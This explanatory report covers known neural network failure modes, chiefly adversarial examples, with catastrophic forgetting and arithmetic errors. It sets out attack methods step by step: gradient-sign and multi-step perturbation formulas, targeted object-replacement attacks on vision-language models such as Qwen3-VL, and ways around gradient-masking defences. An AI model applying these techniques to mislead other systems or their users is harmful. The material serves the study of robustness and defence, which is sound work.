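# Known failure modes of neural networks: brittleness, catastrophic forgetting and arithmetic weakness

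## What are these failures, and in what kind of system do they occur?

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They underlie almost all current artificial intelligence, including image recognition, chatbots and agents that write software. A failure mode is a kind of error that recurs under identifiable conditions. Three well-documented failure modes of neural networks are brittleness, catastrophic forgetting and weakness at exact arithmetic.

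Brittleness is a large loss of accuracy when the input changes in a way that should not matter. Changing a single pixel of a photograph can switch a network's answer from "horse" to "frog", as Soh notes in the lecture slides *7 Revealing Ways AIs Fail*.

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new material. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a small language model to do column arithmetic, and an early version became 16.4 percentage points worse at following written instructions. A standard measure of how well it predicted plain text changed by only 0.65%, so anyone watching only that measure would have missed the loss.

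The wrong sum comes from the same work, in which Mohsenvand gave ten existing language models 220 long additions and multiplications. The best of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, got 217 right. Its three errors were on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits. The wrong answers were complete and in the same form as the correct ones, with nothing to mark them as wrong.

Three errors in 220 could be bad luck, so calling a failure systematic requires enough errors to classify. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands by asking models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits. In most of the wrong answers, the model had either shifted one number sideways before adding or mishandled a carry (the digit passed to the next column) where the column came to exactly 9 or 10. These two mistakes accounted for 92.4% of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those of Claude Opus 4.1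 and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

Whether a particular borderline carry goes wrong still looks roughly like the toss of a biased coin. The failure is systematic in the sense that the columns at risk are predictable, so someone who knows the conditions can pick out the risky sums in advance, though not exactly which ones will come out wrong.

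### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of connected simple processing units, or "neurons". Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The input enters as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to the weights, and the last layer produces the output, often a probability for each possible answer. In an image network, the first layers may respond to edges and simple shapes and the deeper ones to faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Programmers don't write these features in; the network learns them and stores what it learns in its weights. Even the model that Mohsenvand started from, which is tiny by current standards, has about 873 million adjustable numbers.

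Training sets the weights using a loss function, a formula that compares the network's output with the correct answer and returns a single number, which is larger when the output is worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. In an example from the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression*, a probability of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.36 and a probability of 0.30 gives 1.2. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero.

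The method for lowering the loss is gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose very slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the program moves the weights the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far to move. The method is usually compared to a hiker who tries to reach the river at the bottom of a canyon by always walking in the steepest downhill direction. In a network with many layers, the method isn't guaranteed to find the lowest possible loss, just as the hiker may end up in a hollow partway down.

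One training step can be worked out by hand for a single unit that computes the probability that a review is positive. Its two inputs are the number of positive words (3 in this review) and the number of negative words (2). It has a weight for each input plus a constant, all starting at zero, so the initial probability is 0.5. The review is positive, so the gradient of the loss is −1.5 and −1.0 for the two weights and −0.5 for the constant. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update changes them to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. For the same review, the probability is now about 0.67, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.40.

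The weight on negative words has gone up too. After this one step, negative words push the unit's output toward "positive", because the only example so far was a positive review that contained them. More examples would correct this, but the update rule contains nothing about what words mean. It uses the slopes to change the weights in whatever way lowers the loss on the examples supplied.

Developers split their examples into training data, which they use to update the network, and test data, which they use only to measure the result. The test score is more informative than the training score because a network can score perfectly on training data by memorising them. However, test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a good test score is evidence about how the network handles inputs of that kind, in roughly those proportions.

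### Language models, written steps and tools

A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. The splits don't always fall where a person would put them. For GPT-5, the software splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567890 becomes 123, 456, 789 and 0.

The network computes a probability for every token that might come next. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), another chapter of the same textbook, gives a simplified example using the phrase "So long and thanks for", where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A 500-token answer takes 500 rounds. Because of the random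 draw, the same question can get different answers. The system generates the answer to a sum the same way, starting with the leftmost digits.

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses enormous amounts of existing text. No one has to label it, since the correct answer at each point is the token that follows. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that token, averaged over all the tokens in a batch. A digit in a sum has the same weight in that average as any other token.

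Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data, such as instructions paired with good responses. It applies the same update rule to a network that already has abilities worth keeping, so forgetting becomes a practical concern at this stage. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built on the openly available Nemotron 3 Super, lists weaker reasoning and compromised safety among the possible results of fine-tuning. The model's developers mixed some of the base model's old training data into the new data as a precaution.

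Two further additions change what a language model can do without changing its weights at the time of use. One is written step-by-step reasoning, or a chain of thought. A model trained to reason this way writes intermediate steps before its final answer. Those steps become part of the text that the network processes next, so partial results remain available later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that such systems have made large gains in mathematics, coding and science, but use more computation per answer. It also notes that their chains of thought can be irrelevant or circular.

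The other addition is access to outside tools. Software around the model lets it run a program, search the web or store notes, and returns the result as text. A model that pursues a goal through a series of tool calls is called an agent. Bie and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and it usually added numbers by writing a short Python script. It was the only system they tested that stayed close to 100% accuracy as the numbers grew. Its errors occurred when it did not use the tool or copied the tool's answer incorrectly.

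It matters whether a claim about failure concerns the network or the whole system, because a system can add very well even if the network inside it adds unreliably. The remaining errors are then likely to occur where the network interacts with the rest of the system.

### Average and worst case

Most published scores are averages. Suppose two networks read road signs, and 100 of the 10,000 test photographs show signs under snow. Network A misreads only the 100 snowy signs. Network B also makes 100 errors, but they are spread evenly across the test set.

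| | Clear signs (9,900) | Snowy signs (100) | Whole test set | If half the signs are snowy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 100% | 0% | 99% | 50% |
| Network B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Both networks score 99% on the test. In a snowstorm, Network A would give a driver the wrong reading every time. If the weather changes so that half of all signs carry snow, Network A's accuracy falls to 50%, even though the network itself hasn't changed.

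Average-case performance is accuracy over all inputs, with each kind weighted by how often it occurs. Worst-case performance is accuracy on the inputs in a stated set that the system handles worst. When the set is a list of groups, researchers report worst-group accuracy, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines as the lowest accuracy in any one group. Network A's worst-group accuracy is zero.

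Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to minimise the mean loss over all training examples, so a group that makes up 1% of the data contributes 1% of the examples in that mean, however badly the network does on it. The alternative is to minimise the mean loss of whichever group has the highest. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compares the two methods on real networks.

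One test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds placed on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on the test pictures overall, but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. Another test used photographs of celebrities, which the network had to classify by whether the person's hair was blond or dark. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy in the worst group was 41.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

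The training results did not reveal the problem, since accuracy was 99.9% or better in every group. The hair-colour network already fitted almost every training picture, leaving hardly any loss to reduce, so switching to the worst-group objective did nothing at first. The new objective began to work once Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Worst-group accuracy rose by about 45 points to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell by 1.3 points to 93.5%. Most users would presumably accept that trade if they knew it was available.

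These networks were much smaller than today's, so the numbers should not be applied to current ones. The method also requires someone to name the groups beforehand, so a worst-group score covers snow only if someone thought to include it. The set of relevant inputs is far larger when there is a deliberate attacker, because it contains every slightly altered version of every input, and no test set can list them all.

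### Choi's list of 2021

Charles Q. Choi's "7 Revealing Ways AIs Fail", published in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in October 2021, covers several of these problems for general readers. Soh summarises its seven entries as brittleness, embedded bias, catastrophic forgetting, explainability, quantifying uncertainty, common sense and math. This report covers brittleness, catastrophic forgetting and the part of math that involves exact calculation. Quantifying uncertainty is relevant to all three because a network can be very confident when it is wrong.

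These examples describe the networks of their time. Image classifiers that recognised an upright school bus usually failed to recognise one lying on its side. Researchers at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea trained a network to detect one kind of deepfake, a realistic fake image or video. When they trained it on newer kinds, it quickly lost the ability to detect the old ones. Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, described a network that had been trained on hundreds of thousands of worked math problems but scored only about 5% on a test of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. He added that even the best models were less reliable than a pocket calculator.

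Newer systems have replaced the ones Choi described, and parts of the entry on math have become outdated faster than others. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the 5% figure is out of date. The comparison with a pocket calculator held for longer. Early in 2026, Bie and colleagues found that a calculator still easily beat the models they tested at long addition, and the three wrong sums from GPT-6.1 Sol date from October of that year.

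Current models do research-level mathematics and carry out long software tasks with little supervision. This report examines where they still fail.

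## Why can an invisible change to an image alter a network's answer?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually by very little, so that a network gets it wrong. The one-pixel change that made a network classify a horse as a frog is unusual because it alters a single pixel by a large amount. Most attacks on image networks alter nearly every pixel by an amount too small to see.

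Formally, an attacker uses the loss function in the opposite way to training, keeping the weights fixed and changing the input to raise the loss:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, y is the correct answer, θ is again the weights, and δ is the list of changes. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any one number may change. Digital images usually store brightness in 256 levels, so researchers write budgets as fractions with denominator 255. At 1/255, each value can go up or down by at most one level. The altered image is an adversarial example if the network now answers wrongly and a person would still answer correctly. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer counts as success.

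Computing the exact maximum loss is usually infeasible for a large network. Attackers instead search for a high loss by following gradients, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered this weakness in deep networks in 2013. Their altered versions of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, looked identical to the originals. An image altered to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training pictures. Researchers at first attributed the weakness to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples). But networks that had learned different quirks should fail on different images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed nearly the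 opposite cause, that networks behave too much like simple linear formulas.

### Small changes that add up

A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each input by ε can change the output the most by raising every input that has a positive weight and lowering every input that has a negative one, or the reverse. All the small effects then push the output in the same direction. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the output moves by ε × m × n.

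A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high contains 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker changes each number by 1/255. Each change moves the output by about 0.00004. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the changes together move the output by about 5.9. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical total is roughly 0.015, because it grows with the square root of the number of inputs (about 388 here).

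Suppose a unit that turns its output into a probability, like the one that classified reviews, assigns a probability of 95% to the correct answer. The aligned change cuts that to about 5%, while the random change lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A network can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail when someone deliberately chooses a change of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues first checked the argument on a linear classifier. It told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and the worst-case change raised that to 99%. Each pixel could change by up to 0.25 of the brightness range, which is easily visible, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people could still read them.

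For a deep network, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL)

This method takes one gradient calculation and treats the network as if it were linear near the image, but it still worked on networks that aren't linear. One deep network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

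The argument has two gaps. First, the total grows with the number of inputs only if the weights stay the same size. If each weight shrank in proportion as inputs were added, the total would not change. Many inputs alone therefore do not make a network vulnerable, and the argument must also explain why training produces weights that are large in so many directions.

The other gap is that deep networks are not linear, even close to a given image. Many common designs consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined at the edges. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight path from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many of these pieces, and tends to cross more than paths in random directions do. The attack therefore does not stay within one linear piece. The network can still behave almost linearly along the path, since neighbouring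 pieces may slope in similar directions. When Goodfellow and colleagues gradually increased the size of a change, the score for each digit moved in straight segments and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of sizes.

The linear account may also explain transfer, the tendency of an attack made on one network to fool another. If only the general direction of the change matters, and if networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, a direction that fools one should fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a linear classifier the digits they had altered to fool a deep network. When both models got a digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a less linear type of network, which responds strongly only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity did not explain all the shared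 mistakes.

### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separately trained networks become sensitive to the same directions because those directions carry real information about the answer. Pictures of cats may contain faint patterns that pictures of dogs lack and that people never notice. Since training uses whatever lowers the loss, a faint pattern can be as useful to a network as an ear or a tail.

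They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most harmful change within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary images, but an attacker can flip it with a change too small to see.

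In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a picture of a dog, for example, altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so almost every label looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. They picked each new label at random in one version of the experiment, and in the other they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, such as "cat" for all dogs.

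| Training set | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network in the last row scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%. If it had learned from the visible shapes in its training set, it would have called every real dog a cat and scored close to zero, so it must have learned something correct from the alterations.

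Shared non-robust features may also explain transfer, in which adversarial examples made for one network fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures they had altered to fool one particular network. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if this explanation is right.

Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill* that August. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that some of the alterations contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. With random labels, these traces could account for at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy. That leaves most of the effect unexplained, and the objection has less force against the fixed-label version, where each picture's visible features point to the wrong answer. Wallace (2019), in *Learning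 from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a more serious objection. He trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it too did well on correctly labelled ones. Wallace treats Ilyas and colleagues' experiment as a special case of learning from errors. If so, good accuracy after training on wrong labels is weaker evidence for hidden patterns in the alterations than it first appears.

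Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that come from flaws in one classifier rather than from any pattern in the data. These examples did not transfer to other networks, and training on them did not produce a good classifier. This result fits the proposed link between transfer and shared features, but it also shows that non-robust features can't be the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues agree that there may be other causes.

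Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later tested, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, whether these features are useful outside the kind of training that revealed them. They built one set of pictures containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set with labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and with three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in missing patches. They then measured how well a simple classifier could sort pictures using what each network had learned. On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy that normal pictures gave, whatever the training method. For the non-robust features, the figure fell to 31% with the least favourable method.

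Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. Their conclusion is consistent with the finding that ordinary classifiers use these features, but it weakens the broader claim that the features are information about cats and dogs that people miss, because they are much less useful to a network trained differently.

### Features that share space

A third explanation involves how a network stores features. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 500 units has room for 500 directions at right angles to each other. Networks appear to store many more features than that by using overlapping directions, which *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, calls superposition. Because the directions overlap, activating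 one feature slightly changes the readings of others, an effect called interference.

The smallest example has three features and two units. The best the layer can do is space the features 120 degrees apart, like a three-pointed star. Activating one of them by 1 then changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5. In general, if feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the reading of feature j is

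aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

Interference is the sum of the small amounts that other features add to a feature's reading. It usually stays small because any one picture contains only a few features, but an attacker can produce combinations of features that no natural picture contains. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. Activating each of them by 0.2 raises the "cat" reading by 1, as much as a real cat might. The linear argument adds up small effects in the same way, but across pixels instead of features.

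Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them, a setting where researchers know the true features and can measure superposition exactly. They varied the superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, because networks pack in more features when each one is rarer. In general, the more features a network stored per unit, the more damage a small attack did, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs, in turn reduced superposition.

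Gorton and Lewis have only indirect evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, because nobody can yet measure or adjust superposition directly in a full-size network. They used a tool that tries to break a layer's activity into separate features, and it worked better on versions of ResNet18 that resisted attacks. They take this as a sign that those versions have less superposition. They couldn't do the real test, which would be to reduce superposition in ResNet18 and check whether attacks then failed. They also note that they can't say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

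Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, gave toy networks the simpler task of deciding which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. A formula gives the correct answer, so they could check whether a change to the input had fooled the network or changed the correct answer. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, at any limit they tried on the size of the change. When they forced the network to compress the classes into fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the changes closely matched those they had calculated from the overlaps.

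Stevinson and colleagues also give the most precise account of transfer. They varied which inputs tended to occur together in the training data. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% did. On this account, networks trained on similar photographs would share weaknesses because the photographs cause their features to overlap in similar ways.

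The results from image classifiers are more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image network, and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's effects on classes other than the original and the target. When the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the restriction also cut the network's ordinary accuracy to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation only 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on that network, so something other than these overlaps must have contributed. Stevinson and colleagues therefore call superposition sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

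These explanations are partly compatible. Linearity explains how tiny changes add up, while the other two proposals concern which directions are sensitive. Those two differ on what making a network robust would require. If the network relies on patterns that are themselves brittle, it must give up information that helps it on ordinary images. If the problem is overlap between features, the network could keep them all given more room, or it could store fewer. No experiment on a full-size network has yet distinguished between these possibilities.

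### How vulnerable are current models?

Most of these experiments used small classifiers with a fixed list of answers. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures or video along with text and answers in sentences, has had far more training. It is also harder to attack, because the altered image has to mislead the model across different questions.

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tested this on a version of the openly available model Qwen3-VL with about 8 billion weights. They tried to make the model identify a chosen object in place of the real one, using 469 pairs of images and 128 pairs of videos. They counted a replacement as full only if the model named the false object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the real one was. With changes limited to 4/255, or 1.6%, of the brightness range, the attack achieved full replacement for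 38.2% of the images. The rate rose to 64.4% at 8/255 and 72% at 16/255.

Videos needed even smaller changes than images. At 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary digital file can record, 35.9% of the videos met the full standard, while almost no images did. The videos and images came from different collections, so the type of input may not explain the whole difference.

Many of the failed attacks still changed the model's answers. In another 42.4% of the images at 4/255, it answered that the false object was present but either misnamed the main object or answered that the real one was present too. Some answers combined the two scenes into one plausible description. When Zhang and colleagues altered a film clip to resemble a video of someone peeling a potato, the model described a person peeling something with a knife in the film's outdoor setting and included the film's watermark. A reader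 who hadn't seen the clip couldn't tell from such an answer that anything was wrong.

These figures apply to an attacker who has full access to the model's weights and can feed the altered file straight into it. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the changes survive compression or fool other models. They used a single AI model to judge the answers and did not compare its judgments with people's. The attack did about as well on an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, reaching 33.0% at 4/255. There is no reported result for a third model, LLaVA-1.5, because the search did not converge in the allotted steps. Attackers without access to a model have to rely on changes that transfer from another network, usually an open image network. According to Zhang and colleagues, such attacks typically use 8/255 to 16/255.

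Making a model give a wrong answer is much easier than making it give a particular wrong answer. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four smaller open models, limiting the change to about 13/255 and using full access to the part that processes images. For every model, the description no longer matched the original picture in at least 93% of cases. Attacks intended to produce the description of a different, randomly chosen picture succeeded in 41% of cases for Granite-Vision and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision.

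A low success rate in such a test can result from a weak attack as well as a strong model. Zini and colleagues' targeted attack on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded only 9.2% of the time, while Zhang and colleagues reached 33.0% with about a third of the budget and under a stricter standard. Although the two groups used different pictures, and possibly different sizes of the model, it would be risky to treat the 9.2% as a measure of how well Qwen2.5-VL resists attacks.

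## Can a network be made to withstand deliberate attack?

Networks can learn to resist many attacks, but the defences are incomplete, require extra computing power, and reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The most successful method for images so far is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it.

### Training against an attacker

In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the aim of adversarial training as one formula:

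minimise over θ: E [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The part in brackets is the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget ε. E is the average over the training examples. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimize this average worst-case loss.

The program approximates the maximum with an attack made of several small steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a common recipe for the small pictures of CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. The attack starts from a random change within the budget and repeats this update ten times, with α = 2/255:

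δ ← clip( δ + α × sign(∇L) )

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the picture, and "clip" limits the total change to each number to 8/255. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues makes the full allowed change in the direction of the first gradient. Ten smaller steps can change direction as the gradient changes, so they usually reach a higher loss.

The program runs ten attack steps for each weight update, and each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues put the total computation at nine times that of an ordinary training step. The figure is presumably below eleven because an attack step needs slopes for the pixels but not for the weights. The program can't save work by preparing the attacks in advance, because each weight update alters which change to a picture is most harmful.

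### Why so many defences failed

Researchers proposed many defences that needed less computation, but most were later broken. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, sometimes without their inventors realising it. The three researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

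One defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows it stops making progress. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if that step were absent, which is often accurate enough to find them. Defences that add randomness had a similar weakness, because an attacker could average the gradient over many random draws.

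Most of the original tests of these defences used attacks designed for undefended networks. Such tests give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, the share of answers still right under attack, because a better attack may lower it. Adversarial training, one of the two approaches that did not depend on hiding the gradient, held up under attack.

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. A picture counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four. One attack uses no gradients, so it can expose a defence that merely hides its gradients. The public ranking RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare defended networks. A fixed suite makes scores comparable, but testing an unusual defence still requires an attack designed for it.

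### A guarantee for small changes

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 how to obtain one for large networks through randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. That answer is guaranteed for every change of length less than

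R = (σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. p_A is the probability of the most common answer under noise, and p_B is that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. These convert to 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

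The proof relies on the noise and holds regardless of what happens inside the network. If an attacker shifts the picture, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount. When the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the mix of answers cannot change much. In the example, a shift of length 0.5 can reduce the leading answer's probability from 99% to 91% at worst. The shift would have to reach 1.16 before that probability could fall to 50% and the runner-up could tie.

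Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph 224 pixels square, moves each number by about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers, so the same length allows a change of about 5/255 to each, still below the 8/255 usually allowed in tests.

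The system also has to estimate the probabilities by running the network many times. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. They certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. More noise extends the radius but makes the pictures harder to classify.

### What robustness costs

Adversarially trained networks score higher on the standard tests, although their robustness is not proven. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 such networks in RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust network for CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, while an ordinary network scores close to zero under that attack. But the robust network still gets about a quarter of attacked pictures wrong, and on unaltered pictures it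 makes about 13 times as many errors as the best ordinary network, which scores 99.5%.

The first two columns of scores below are averages over all the robust networks in each test. The gaps are how far, in percentage points, their clean accuracy falls below that of ordinary networks.

| Test and attack budget | Robust networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to same or similar design |
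| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per number | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per number | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per number | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The gap to the best ordinary network overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because that network may have a better design or more training data. The last column gives a fairer comparison, although about half of its comparisons use a related design because no one had published a score for the exact design. The ImageNet figure of 8.5 points is the most dependable because all 30 of its comparisons use the same design.

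Researchers disagree about whether a better method could avoid this loss of clean accuracy, and the answer depends partly on whether Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features. The loss has shrunk over time. On CIFAR-10, robust networks from 2019 averaged 87.0% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 91.4%. A system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one has come closest to the best ordinary network, with a gap of 4.3 points.

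### Is there a ceiling?

More computing power also helps, and Bartoldson and colleagues tried to forecast how far. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial pictures, and varied how realistic the pictures were. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfectly realistic training pictures, two of their three formulas reduce to

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

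N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. When loss is converted to accuracy, the formula implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%.

The researchers also used the formulas to divide their computing budget better between network size and data. The resulting network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. Getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time.

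Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether people would do any better. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the new network. Assuming they would have classified all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set was 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid, either because no object was recognisable or because the picture now clearly showed something other than its label. For example, an attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people.

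Excluding these 727 pictures, which are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Part of the apparent shortfall in robustness therefore comes from the test, but the network still scores 17 points below the human estimate.

The forecast and the human figure are both near 90%, which is suggestive, but I would not put much weight on the match. The forecast extends the fitted curve to hundreds of millions of times the computing used for the largest training run and assumes the same general design and training method. The human figure comes from three project members, who viewed pictures that an attack had altered to fool one particular network.

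Little since then has tested the forecast. The current record of 75.28% dates from 2024 and is only 1.6 points higher, and RobustBench listed no newer networks when Bunzel compiled the comparison in July 2026. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models, some trained on billions of pictures. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in the attacks' success rate, and a tenfold increase in weights with a drop of about 13. The results support slow improvement with scale, but they don't bear directly on the 90% ceiling, because the attacks were visible changes, such as geometric patterns laid over the picture, with no limit on how much each pixel could change.

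### The case of KataGo

Programs that play the board game Go should be easier to defend than image recognition systems. The best Go programs play far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs face an opponent throughout training because they learn by playing against themselves. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

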